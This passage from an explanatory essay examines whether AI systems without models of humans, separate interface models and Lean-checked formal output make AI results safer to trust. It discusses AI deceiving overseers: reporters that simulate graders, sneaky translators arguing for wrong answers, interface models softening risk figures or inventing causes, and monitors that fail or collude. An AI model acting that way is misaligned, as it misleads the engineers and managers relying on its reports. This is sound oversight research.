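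Shah agreed that oversight gets harder when the behaviour people want is close to manipulation, but he was much more optimistic about oversight in general. He also thought that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task, and much less on where its training feedback comes from. A system that learns to design transistors will mostly learn about transistors even if people grade its work, while one that learns to sell things has to learn about people whoever grades it.

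Garrabrant replied that when people oversee how a system reasons, they give it information about people, even if the task doesn't. Shah, who hadn't appreciated this before the conversation, distinguished feedback on results from feedback on reasoning. Feedback on results can be largely independent of people, since a prediction in physics is either right or wrong, but feedback on reasoning can't be, because nobody has a standard of good reasoning that is independent of how humans think. Shah guessed that feedback on reasoning would multiply the human information in a physics system by 10, a number he admitted to making up, and increase it by about 1% in a sales system.

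This is a problem for anyone who wants a domain-restricted system that also explains how it reached its results. If people grade its reasoning, it will learn what kinds of reasoning they accept, but if they grade only its results, it may reason in ways that nobody can follow. Garrabrant and Shah both recognized the second danger. Garrabrant considered the two dangers too different to compare directly and wanted research on both approaches. Shah thought the human-oversight approach was over 100 times more likely to work.

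Shah also expected the safety advantage of avoiding human models to disappear at some point. He mostly accepted that a system somewhat smarter than people would be safer if it knew little about them. But a vastly more intelligent system with its own goals might seek more resources, which would give it a reason to study the people around it, and it could learn about them very quickly.

### STEM AI

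The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger had already outlined a system of this kind in 2020, under the name "STEM AI". Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering or mathematics, and use transparency tools, which examine a model's internal processing, to make sure that it never dealt with anything else. Hubinger drew on Kumar and Garrabrant's essay and expected the model to be much less able to deceive people than one with complex models of human behaviour.

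He didn't think the restriction would be enough alone, because a model limited to its assigned problems could still create other models with a wider scope. He suggested that developers could either try to prevent the model from running any optimization process of its own or make sure that any such process optimized only for the immediate task.

Hubinger expected people to use STEM AI for technical work such as protein folding or nanotechnology, which he thought could cure major illnesses and be worth a great deal of money. Restricting it to technical problems would still rule out many other uses. It couldn't be used to make later AI systems safe, for example, because that requires thinking about people and what they want, which STEM AI must never do. The technology it produced might therefore make advanced AI easier to build without making it any more likely to be safe.

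The proposal doesn't discuss how people would read or check the results, but this hardly matters for protein folding. Shah's example of superhuman scientific work without human models was AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. It produces a set of positions for a protein's atoms, and biologists can check these against a structure measured in the laboratory, even if nobody explains the prediction to them. But Shah would have bet against training a system to reason well about science in general without human models, because learning to reason from people seemed much easier.

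Hubinger also discussed "microscope AI", in which researchers train a model only to make predictions and then examine its internals to find out what it has learned. The model doesn't need to know anything about readers, because the researchers can explain what they find. Hubinger was unsure how much they could extract, since that depends on how good transparency tools become.

### What people have to be able to judge

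The argument for independent audits assumes that people can recognize a good result without the system's help. In the transit example, 90% of good designs looked good and 5% of bad ones did. If the system had no model of human understanding, fewer of its good designs might look good, or more of its bad ones might. The table repeats the calculation for other cases, again with invented numbers, and assumes in each case that 10% of designs are good.

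| Case | Good designs that look good | Bad designs that look good | Chance that a good-looking design is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system doesn't know what people approve of | 90% | 5% | 67% |
| It has learned what looks good | 90% | 50% | 17% |
| It doesn't know, and its designs are hard to read | 30% | 5% | 40% |
| It doesn't know, and it makes unfamiliar mistakes | 90% | 20% | 33% |
| People can't tell good designs from bad | 5% | 5% | 10% |

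When designs are hard to read, people reject most of the good ones, and the few designs they accept are less trustworthy because a larger share of them passed by accident. In the last row, an approved design is no more likely to be good than one picked at random, even though the system hasn't manipulated anyone.

The fourth row is there because Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to make mistakes that don't resemble human ones. An agent might write a test for whether a model is scheming and name the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model. A human researcher is unlikely to do this, so a reviewer may not think to look for it. They are writing about agents that learn from human data, and a system trained on much less human data would presumably make stranger mistakes. They also warn that some AI-generated arguments may rely on concepts that people can't follow,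 in which case reviewers couldn't find the errors however carefully they looked.

How serious this is depends on the kind of output. Bowkis and colleagues call a task "crisp" if it has clear criteria for success, as proving a theorem does, and "fuzzy" if it doesn't. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus. The dangerous ones are those where human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about an AI's safety. Carlsmith reaches a similar view in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, where he is most optimistic about automating safety research that people can evaluate with experiments or formal methods. He calls the rest "conceptual", a category defined by how people can evaluate the research, not by the skills needed to produce it.

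The inspection system might report a flaw at a certain position in a weld, which a second inspector could check by scanning the same spot. It might predict that the weld will crack through after about 600 more pressure cycles. An engineer could check this by redoing the calculation, though that would take longer and depend on the same assumptions about loads. Or it might advise that the plant can safely run until spring, which no measurement can settle because it also depends on how much risk is acceptable. The system has equally little information about people in all three cases, but each output is harder to check independently than the one before.

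Measurement also reduces the need to keep human models out. Kumar and Garrabrant worry about approval because the people auditing the transit design have only their own judgement of whether it gives them what they want. But planners could simulate passengers' journeys and measure travel times and reliability, much as a commenter on the essay suggested. A system couldn't improve those figures by knowing the planners' tastes, although it could still exploit errors in the simulation.

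Keeping human models out of a system protects people more when they have only their own judgement to rely on. But they are also more likely to need an explanation then, and a system without a human model is poorly equipped to give one. The case for doing without human models is therefore strongest for results that people can judge unaided but could be fooled about. For example, the engineer can follow the crack calculation but might accept a doubtful assumption if the report presented it well.

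## The case for a separate interface model

In Kumar and Garrabrant's essay, an AI that designs a transit system has to find a good design and give people evidence that it is good. Only presenting the evidence seems to need much knowledge of people, so developers could leave that to a separate interface model. Readers would get explanations suited to them, and the design model still couldn't tailor its designs to their tastes.

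### How the work is divided

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report on how advanced AI might develop as a collection of services, sketches this kind of architecture for engineering design. A conversational interface turns what users say, draw or point to into an informal description of what they want. Another layer turns that description into a technical specification and refines the specification as the objectives become clearer. The core of the system then generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the specification. Drexler notes that human engineers already organize design work in much the same way.

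For the cracking weld, a split system might work like this (the figures are invented):

1. The manager asks whether the plant can keep running until the spring shutdown, three months away.
2. The interface model turns the question into a formal task: calculate the probability that the crack will go through the wall within 450 pressure cycles, given these scans and these loads.
3. The solver returns a probability of 8%, a central estimate of 600 cycles, the position of the flaw and the assumptions behind the calculation.
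4. The interface model tells the manager that the vessel will probably last until the shutdown but has about one chance in twelve of cracking through first. It writes a longer report for the engineer.

The solver needs knowledge of fracture mechanics, and it never receives the manager's words. The interface model needs knowledge of how managers phrase requests and what they tend to misread. It also needs a fair amount of engineering knowledge, or it will set the wrong task and leave out important assumptions. Everything that passes between the two is in a fixed format, so people can log it and inspect it later.

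The number of plans the solver returns also matters. If it returns only one repair plan, the interface model can only affect how that plan is described. An interface model that gets to choose among 20 plans can pick the one the manager will like best, which removes much of the benefit of using a solver that has no model of people.

Drexler divides the work, but his design doesn't require the solver to be ignorant of people. Its core accounts for constraints that are "tacit and general", and he wants models of human concerns and approval to guide the design process, so that it includes features people take for granted and drops options they would hate. In *reframing superintelligence llms 4 years*, his later review of the report, he took language models as evidence that a system can know a lot about the world and still stick to a narrow task.

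### Why keep the solver away from people's questions

A simpler design would have a single system do everything while its developers hid facts about people from it. Paul Christiano, then at the Alignment Research Center, considered this idea in 2021. He worried that if people train a system by grading its answers to questions, it can score well either by reporting what it has worked out or by predicting what the graders would say. A system that knew nothing about people couldn't make those predictions.

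Like Kumar and Garrabrant, Christiano expected some information about people to leak through anything they make. A drawing of a pressure vessel, for example, divides it into the parts that engineers have names for. Training a system to answer people's questions leaks more, because the graded answers contain enough information to work out how people see the world. An engineer who marks thousands of answers about which welds are "sound" teaches the system what engineers mean by the word and what evidence they accept for it.

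He was also uneasy about relying on a fixed set of facts to stay hidden from an increasingly capable system, and he preferred methods that would still work if the system understood people well. He conceded that hiding information defeats his particular arguments for why honest answers are hard to train, and said he might return to it if other approaches failed.

Developers could try to keep the system ignorant of people by training a second model to extract facts about people from the system's internal states, and penalizing the system whenever the second model succeeds. But this test only works if the second model doesn't already know those facts, since otherwise it could answer correctly without using the system's internal states. If developers keep the second model too weak to learn the facts itself, the system may hold them in a form the second model can't read.

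Christiano's argument is a reason to keep the solver out of question-answering. If the solver only receives formal tasks, its developers can grade it on results, such as whether the crack grew as predicted. Shah had noted that such feedback can be largely independent of people. The solver would still learn something about people from drawings and operating records, but it would avoid learning more about them from being trained to answer their questions. The interface model does answer people's questions, so it gets the training that worried Christiano.

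### The same problem in the interface model

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case with a similar division. An AI guards a diamond in a vault. A "predictor" forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose plans whose forecast video looks good. A video can look good because the diamond is safe or because somebody has tampered with the camera. To forecast the video correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere, so the designers add a "reporter" that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

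Two different reporters would get all of these cases right. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's knowledge into terms that people use, and reports that the diamond is gone if the predictor represents it as gone. A "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would believe, and reports that the diamond is there whenever the video is convincing. Christiano and colleagues couldn't say which one training would produce. If people label even a few cases wrongly, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

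The human simulator might also be easier to learn. Christiano argues in *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* that an honest reporter needs a mapping from the AI's concepts to human ones, which could be very complicated. A reporter that imitates people doesn't need this mapping, because it only has to predict what people would infer from the same video. Christiano wasn't confident about this, and thought the mapping might turn out to be simple.

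Even an honest mapping loses information. If the AI represents bacteria and people have no such concept, it can only tell them that Alice is sick, and her illness will look random to them. Christiano tentatively concluded that people could accept this loss, because events they can't understand harm them only through consequences they can understand. For example, an engineer might have no word for a feature of the steel that is important in the solver's calculations, but could still ask whether the weld will leak.

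*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that if graders make mistakes that a system can learn to predict, any system that does as well as possible by the graders' standard will be dishonest. If the graders make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a system that simulates them. In one of the paper's examples, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect and gets every label right. A model trained on those labels may learn to recognize correct code or to predict the engineer's verdict, and the difference won't show until the model meets a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

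The theorem shows that dishonesty is possible, but not how likely it is. It also covers only training that treats equally capable systems alike, so it doesn't rule out methods that favour honest ones, perhaps by examining their internals.

The weld system could avoid part of the problem by giving the interface model only the solver's formal output. A program could then compare the report with that output. However, the interface model couldn't report anything missing from the output, for example that the solver's estimate depends on one doubtful sensor. An interface model that read the solver's internal state might detect this, but nobody would have a separate record to compare with its answers.

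### A translator trained apart from its solver

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, built a small split system for school mathematics problems. They wanted its solutions to be checkable, meaning that a weaker checker accepts the correct ones and can't be fooled by incorrect ones. In an earlier experiment, a single model trained to be both correct and checkable had become less accurate, a loss known as the legibility tax. Kim and Lee divided the work among four components:

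- The solver learns only to get the right answer. Kim and Lee then freeze it.
- The faithful translator rewrites the solver's working as a clear solution. It earns a reward for keeping the solver's final answer and, provided it does so, for convincing the verifier.
- The sneaky translator also receives the correct answer, and its task is to convince the verifier of a different one.
- The verifier, a smaller model, reads a problem and a solution and estimates the probability that the answer is right. It loses reward when its estimates are wrong.

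In each round of training, the translators learn to convince the current verifier, and a new verifier then learns to judge their solutions along with those from earlier rounds.

Kim and Lee study a game in which the verifier commits to a way of scoring solutions and the translators respond as well as they can. They prove that the players are in equilibrium exactly when the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer, the verifier fully accepts every faithful translation whose answer is correct, and the verifier gives no credit to any wrong solution that anyone could write. The main step in the proof is that if some wrong solution could earn credit, the sneaky translator would use it, and the verifier would do worse than it could have.

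The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach the equilibrium, or that people will find the translations readable. Its conditions would still hold if the verifier could solve every problem itself and checked only the final answer, ignoring the working. Any pressure to write clearly comes from using a verifier that is too weak to solve every problem itself.

Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7b for the solver and the translators, and Qwen2-1.5B for the verifier. Both models are small and old by current standards. On 1,024 test problems, the trained solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time, a difference of one problem. The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases. A single model trained to be both correct and checkable was right only 22.3% of the time.

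The gap between 56.9% and 22.3% probably overstates the benefit of splitting the system. The single model had to write its solution without reasoning privately first, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may be another main cause of its low score. They also changed several details of the earlier method and used different models. The translated samples were shorter and better organized, but no people took part, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone found the translated solutions easier to check.

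The 99.8% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the translator mostly had to copy. Its instructions included the solver's final answer and a direction to end with it. Faithfulness here means only that the translator's final answer matches the solver's. In one sample problem, people borrowed 42 books from a library yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translator works out 42 and 126, then answers 168 without adding them. The sneaky translator goes through the same two steps and answers 126, so the working gives a reader as much support for the wrong answer as for the right one.

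A faithful translator also has to present the solver's mistakes, and the solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems. In the theoretical game, the translator gets a higher reward for presenting these wrong answers convincingly. In the actual training, Kim and Lee replaced that extra reward with a penalty, but the penalty for being less convincing than average was larger, so the translator still had some incentive to make wrong answers look good.

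All the components started from models trained on large amounts of human text, so the experiment can't show whether the design would work with a solver that has learned little about people. It does show that one model can learn to get answers right before another learns to present them, with almost no loss of accuracy.

### What the interface could do to the weld report

An interface model could leave out the solver's assumption that the plant will keep running at its present pressure. It could replace an 8% chance of cracking through with the milder "expected to remain serviceable until the shutdown". If the engineer asked why this weld was failing and the solver hadn't worked out a cause, the interface model could invent one. Its training data would include accounts of many failed welds, so it could offer a plausible cause such as "incomplete fusion during manufacture". The engineer would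 then repair the weld without fixing the bracket that is straining it. By Kim and Lee's measure, all of these reports could be faithful, provided they ended with the figure of 600 cycles.

It could also set the wrong task. If the plant runs harder in winter, 450 cycles is too few for three months, and the solver will give a correct answer for a shorter period than the one intended. Errors like this in formal statements are hard to notice because the report still matches the calculation.

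An interface model trained on managers' ratings will probably learn that managers dislike shutdowns. The worry about approval then moves from the solver to the interface model. This is still an improvement, because approval hasn't affected the calculation, and people can compare the report with a record of the calculation. A single system with a model of its readers might have tailored the calculation itself to them.

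Drexler suggests changing what an adviser is optimized for. If rejected advice achieves nothing, then

expected benefit = P(client accepts the advice) × expected benefit if the client accepts it.

If an adviser is optimized for the probability that the client accepts its advice multiplied by the benefit if they do, it can improve its score by making acceptance more likely, for instance by playing down the risks. It gains nothing from this if it is optimized only for the benefit if the client accepts. Drexler warns that competition may still favour systems whose advice is appealing. Optimizing only for the benefit also requires someone to measure it, and for a written explanation the easiest thing to measure is whether the reader liked it.

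### Checks on the interface

One way to check a translation is to translate it back and compare the result with the original. *Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami et al., 2026) describes Theo, a system that uses this method to check its translations of research mathematics into Lean. A program first removes the comments that the AI wrote in its code, since they could bias the check. A model that hasn't seen the original theorem then translates the Lean back into ordinary language, and Theo compares the result with the original to find missing or extra assumptions. Theo also compares the Lean directly with the original. It runs both checks on two different models, and one confirmed error is enough to reject the translation. Human experts still reviewed the results, because no program can certify that a formal statement means the same as an ordinary sentence.

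For the weld, a model given only the finished report would fill in the solver's output form as best it could. Comparing the two forms would show whether the report had left out loads the solver listed or added a cause the solver had left blank. If the model couldn't recover the 8%, the report had probably softened it. This check only catches changes to things the form covers. It also tests whether another model can recover the content, not whether the manager understands it, so the manager may still take the 600 cycles for a safe allowance.

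Developers could instead have a second interface model write its own report from the same output, and flag any differences. How well this works depends on how independent the two models are. Suppose each leaves out the load assumption in 5% of reports. If their omissions are unrelated, both will leave it out in 0.25% of cases. If half of each model's omissions come from a shared cause, such as similar training data, both will leave it out in about 2.6%, ten times as often. To prevent AI systems from colluding, Drexler recommends in *reframing superintelligence llms 4 years* that critics have different knowledge and roles and no memory of earlier exchanges. These conditions would help here too, but two models that have learned that managers dislike shutdowns may soften the same sentence without colluding.

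Access to the raw output is the only one of these safeguards that doesn't rely on another model. An engineer can look up the loads and redo the calculation. A manager can't, but ordinary software could copy the 8% and the 600 cycles straight into the manager's report, where the interface model couldn't alter them. Raw output is much less useful when it is enormous, like the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

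Translating back looks like the best general check, since it can catch omissions and inventions even in reports whose readers couldn't follow the calculation. Copying the most important figures directly is easy and protects them completely, so both are worth doing. A second interface model adds less unless its developers train it quite differently. None of these checks can catch an error already in the solver's output, and only a person who knows what the manager meant can be sure that the interface model set the right task.

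### Building the explanation into the solver

These checks also can't give the engineer a cause if the solver never worked one out. Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict without pursuing goals, would produce explanations as part of finding the answer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a version in which a world model generates theories to explain the data, and a separate inference machine uses them to estimate the probability of an answer. Both work with logical statements in ordinary or formal language.

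Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, call the main components of their system the Predictor and the Explainer. Given a question about the weld, the Explainer might propose the statement "the bracket stiffens the shell beside this weld". The Predictor would estimate how likely this statement is to be true and, if it is true, how likely the crack is to go through the wall. It would average over several such statements to reach its answer, and could return them as an explanation. Training penalizes sets of statements whose probabilities are inconsistent, so it should penalize a rationale that sounds good but doesn't support the conclusion. Kim and Lee's translator faces no direct penalty of this kind and can leave out the addition as long as the verifier accepts its output.

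Scientist AI's solver would contain knowledge of people, since it would learn from human writing, though in a changed form. If an inspector wrote that a vessel was sound, the training data would record that the inspector wrote this and treat whether the vessel was sound as a separate, unknown fact. People could then ask about the vessel itself rather than what an inspector would say about it. Bengio and colleagues set out what this conversion has to achieve but don't provide a finished method for it.

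They also acknowledge that they haven't fully solved the problem of the vault, because the system's internals might contain beliefs that never appear in any statement. Friedl and colleagues hold that their results apply to Scientist AI as well. Whether training would produce a system that simulates its graders depends on whether training favours either honest or dishonest systems when the two are equally able. Bengio and colleagues expect it to favour honest ones, because one fact about a vessel can explain what many people wrote about it, which is more compact than predicting each person's words separately. They present this as an assumption that experiments still have to test.

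Even if it holds, nothing in the design fits the explanation to a particular reader. An engineer could probably work through a list of statements with probabilities, but the manager would still need a person or an interface model to pick out the one-in-twelve chance.

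## Can people use results given in a formal language?

An interface model can make a solver's results readable, but then people have to check the interface model too. A solver could instead give its results in a formal output language, whose rules are exact enough that a program can check what the solver writes. Mathematicians have begun to rely on these languages for some of their most important results, and their experience shows how much of the checking a program can do.

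### How a proof assistant moves trust

Mathematicians take many results on trust because none of them can personally verify every result they use. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck" and presents Lean, a proof-checking program known as a proof assistant, as a way around it.

Mejari, Piga and Forgione (2026), in *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*, show engineers how this works with a tiny example: if a number ρ is less than 1, then 1 − ρ is greater than 0. The author of the Lean code first writes the statement, which consists of the number, the assumption ρ < 1 and the conclusion 0 < 1 − ρ. The proof follows, and it transforms the conclusion until there is nothing left to show:

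1. Lean's library contains the fact that 0 < a − b exactly when b < a. With 1 for a and ρ for b, the conclusion becomes ρ < 1.
2. That is the assumption, so the proof is finished.

A small program inside Lean, the kernel, checks each step of a proof, whether a professor or a language model wrote it. People who rely on the proof need to trust only the kernel, not the proof's author. Many experts have examined the kernel, and it has several independent versions. It can still contain mistakes. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's blog about Lean, mentions a recent one, which is a good reason to run more than one checker on an important proof.

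Formal proof is the best case for the view that checkable output is enough. In the transit example, an AI that had learned what planners like could get half of its bad designs past them. A sound proof-checking kernel rejects every invalid proof, however much the proof's author knows about the people who will rely on it.

The kernel's strictness can also expose assumptions that human readers have missed. Mejari and colleagues used Lean to check a lemma from a standard engineering textbook. The lemma concerns a filter that turns random noise into a measured signal, and it says that the inverse filter recovers the noise. Its proof changes the order of an infinite double sum, and Lean would not accept this step without a justification. The step can in fact fail. Suppose the signal at each moment is the noise minus half of the previous moment's noise, and the noise at time t happens to be 2⁻ᵗ.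 The signal is then

2⁻ᵗ − ½ × 2⁻⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ = 2⁻ᵗ − 2⁻ᵗ = 0

at every moment, so the inverse filter gives 0 instead of the noise. Random noise has no chance of following such a pattern exactly, and the corrected lemma holds with probability one. The people found the counterexample themselves, but they went looking because Lean had rejected the step.

### What the kernel can't check

The kernel only establishes that a proof supports its formal statement. Somebody still has to decide whether the statement says what people meant.

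In an example from *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026), someone asks an AI to write "3/2 = 1.5" in Lean, and the AI doesn't specify what kind of numbers these are. Lean treats 3 and 2 as natural numbers and discards the remainder when dividing them, so the answer is 1. The AI can end up with the statement 3/2 = 1 and a valid proof of it.

The same slip could be dangerous in the weld report. If the weld lasts 600 cycles, it will have used 450/600, or 75%, of its life by the spring shutdown. In whole-number division, 450/600 is 0, so the kernel would accept a system's proof that the weld will have used less than half of its life by then.

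Even famous theorems are easy to misstate. Fermat's last theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so the theorem is false if stated for all of them, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, point out that an AI could make this mistake and produce a formally certified proof that Fermat's last theorem is false.

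Yanahama and Sannai list five kinds of error that researchers have found in formal statements. The table illustrates them with an invented claim about the weld: "However the plant runs, as long as the pressure stays below 20 bar, the crack will not go through the wall within 450 cycles."

| Kind of error | What the formal statement might say |
|---|---|
| A definition doesn't match | "Crack size" means length along the surface instead of depth |
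| An assumption is missing or extra | The pressure stays below 10 bar |
| Another goal replaces the intended one | The crack grows by less than 1 mm per cycle |
| "All" and "some" change places | There is some way to run the plant so that the crack doesn't go through |
| Numbers have the wrong default type | The weld has used 450/600 = 0 of its life |

### How people review formal statements

A large Lean project can contain thousands of definitions and theorems, and a mistake in one definition can change the meaning of every theorem that uses it. Yanahama and Sannai built a tool that picks out what people need to read. It starts from the main theorems and collects every definition used in their statements, then everything those definitions depend on. It skips whatever is used only in proofs, because Lean's kernel has already checked the proofs. It also assumes that Lean's main library, Mathlib,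 is correct.

In one project on the mathematics of random motion, this reduced the number of items behind a main theorem from 227 to 14. The average reduction was 94–99% in three projects consisting mostly of proofs, but only 27% in a cryptography project consisting mostly of definitions. Yanahama and Sannai counted items and didn't measure how long people took to review them.

How much work is left for people depends on how many new definitions a result needs, and it can need many even when the theorem is one sentence long. Xena describes a formal proof by the company Axiom of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of a certain kind of algebraic structure. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the formal statement means. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the exceptional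 cases, and thought the strongest evidence for the statement's correctness was that Axiom's system had proved it. Presumably a wrong definition would have made the theorem false, and so impossible to prove.

Readers can also misunderstand what "checked in Lean" covers. When OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of the results came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of these doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code proved the main theorem in these cases, but readers could easily assume it did, much as the engineer assumes that a report of "cracks" means no corrosion.

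*EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) aims to make formal checking available to researchers who don't know Lean. The project covers the mathematics of auctions, matching markets and similar subjects, and by July 2026 it had fully formalized 20 papers. An AI agent translates a paper into Lean and collects its definitions and theorem statements in one short file. Other AI agents compare these with the paper, partly by translating them back from Lean. A dashboard then shows each original statement beside its Lean version so that a person can check whether the two match.

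Garg found that errors were most common in the translation into Lean, where the code might, for example, assume something that the theorem was supposed to prove. The agents that judge the translations run on the same AI system as the agent that writes them, so they may miss the same errors. People had rarely used the dashboard, and Garg expects that most users won't know enough Lean to use it well. The paper prints the project's definition of Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing among uncertain options. The definition is only a few lines long, but Garg says that people unfamiliar with Lean, including Garg, can't easily tell whether it is right.

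A researcher can know a subject well and still be unable to tell whether a formal statement about it is correct. This matters for a domain-restricted system, whose users would mostly be engineers and scientists who have never learned a proof language.

### How well people understand formal specifications

Engineers sometimes use formal languages to specify how a machine should behave over time. Researchers often say that people can interpret these specifications, but *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found little evidence for this. It identified 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made the claim, and none had tested it on anyone but its own authors.

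Siu and colleagues tested 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. They used signal temporal logic, in which a formula can require a measured quantity to stay below some value throughout a period, or to drop below it at some point in that period. Participants saw the starting position of a game of capture the flag on a grid, along with a specification that the blue team's plan had to meet. They had to decide whether the specification was valid, meaning that every plan that met it would win, whether no plan could meet it, or whether some plan could meet it and still lose. Each participant judged 30 cases after instructions and practice questions with feedback.

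On average, participants were right 45% of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants were biased towards that answer. They were usually right about valid specifications, but usually wrong about those that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan, although a single losing plan is enough to make a specification invalid.

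Familiarity with formal methods helped, but its correlation with participants' scores was weak (0.28), and participants who had it were just as confident when wrong as when right. Writing the formulas out in English made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants preferred it. Unfamiliar symbols therefore can't have been the main problem. Participants probably struggled mainly to work out what the rules allowed.

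The test was artificial in some ways. Participants were new to the task, mistakes had little consequence for them, and even experts in formal methods rarely check specifications by hand. Each question had a definite answer that a program could have computed. Perhaps people shouldn't do this kind of checking at all. They could instead state the outcome they want, such as "blue wins", and have a program check whether the specification guarantees it.

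However, people also make mistakes when they state what they want. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied this in linear temporal logic, a related language with operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". They had the idea after a research talk in which the speaker made a mistake while introducing the logic and nobody in the audience noticed. They surveyed classes of 90 and 57 students, then 29 researchers who had used the logic, and then 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. Participants translated between formulas and English, and judged whether sequences of events satisfied a formula.

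Translating English into formulas caused the most errors. Siu and colleagues summarize the misconceptions, which included wrong ideas about what "eventually" and "until" mean, and a tendency to leave out "eventually" or "always" or to add them by accident. These errors are easy to make because the logic departs slightly from ordinary English:

- "The alarm sounds until the operator resets it" doesn't promise in English that anyone will reset the alarm. In the logic, "until" does promise this.
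- "If the valve opens, the alarm sounds" is a standing rule in English. Without "always", the formula covers only the first moment.
- "The light comes on after one or more steps" needs both "next" and "eventually", because "eventually" alone is satisfied if the light is on already.

Participants did much better at turning formulas into English. An engineer might therefore do better to describe the requirement in ordinary words, let a model translate it, and review the formula than to write the formula. But this again requires an interface model, and some of its errors will resemble the ones people make.

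### The Riemann hypothesis

Formal output can work well for the Riemann hypothesis because its statement is already settled. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line, which would limit how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced his proof with Claude in a four-page note on 20 November 2026. The 17 million lines of Lean fill 175,187 files and also prove a more general version of the hypothesis. McBurnett quotes Alpöge as saying of the work, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

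The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds for certifying the proof:

1. The formal statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same raw proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly the one in Mathlib.
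4. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with their own formal proof, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

Only the first of these required people to judge what a statement means, and they had done that before the proof existed. Programs did everything else, which is why checking 17 million lines took a day.

The result also held up when its proof was completely rewritten. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that on 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a 200th of the original length. The theorem statements were identical, so nobody had to review them again, and the new proof passed every check the next day. Sernau's team also posted a "readable" edition about four times as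 long as the compact one, which suggests that a shorter proof isn't always easier to read.

Explaining the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein is writing a guide to it with the help of three AI systems. The version of 22 November is 265 pages long and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other hypotheses in classical terms, but does not prove any of them outright. Three days later, Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) noted that the proof still lacked a complete human explanation and recognition from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution.

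A system can know a great deal about readers and still deliver a proof without an explanation, if nobody requires one or if the explanation is harder to produce than the proof. Claude learned from a vast amount of human writing and explains mathematics to people every day, so it would be wrong to blame the lack of an explanation here on a missing model of human understanding. In August, Anthropic had announced a weaker result on the Riemann hypothesis by a research version of Claude, with a paper by Claude and a formal proof. Two mathematicians then wrote a concise note on it for experts.

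*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), an essay about an earlier AI proof, attributes the proof's unreadability to training. In mathematics, the most important reward is for proofs that the checker accepts, whether or not people can follow them. If this is right, a domain-restricted system trained in the same way would probably produce unreadable proofs too, and giving it a model of human understanding wouldn't fix the problem.

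### What mathematicians miss

*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) compares the proof to "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that astonished human experts in 2016. Mathematicians can already use the hypothesis as a step in other proofs, whether or not they understand why it is true. But many of them think they need more than a correct answer.

The mathematician Terence Tao argued in a public lecture in the summer, months before Alpöge's announcement, that his field should give less credit for generating proofs, especially for being first, and more for what he calls "proof digestion". As McBurnett reports, this includes explaining, reviewing and publishing proofs, and finding the "right proof" of a result to replace its first one. The thirteen unproved hypotheses in Rubinstein's guide give some idea of how much digestion the Riemann proof still needs.

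Klowden and Tao say that an undigested proof lacks the story of a good human proof, which shows which steps matter most, which are new and which are routine. The story also helps readers see whether the method would work elsewhere and whether the argument could still hold despite a small error. They worry that an AI trained only for formal correctness could produce "odorless" proofs that pass every test but teach people very little. Much of what these proofs lack is motivation, analogy and rules of thumb, which can't be formalized, so a proof assistant can't check for them.

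De Toffoli and Duede note that proofs by human mathematicians often have gaps, rely on tacit assumptions and contain small mistakes. They think such proofs can still succeed, but they don't count even a flawless proof as a proof if it is unintelligible. Tao's proposal is easier to accept, since a person who thinks the hypothesis is fully proved can still want somebody to explain it.

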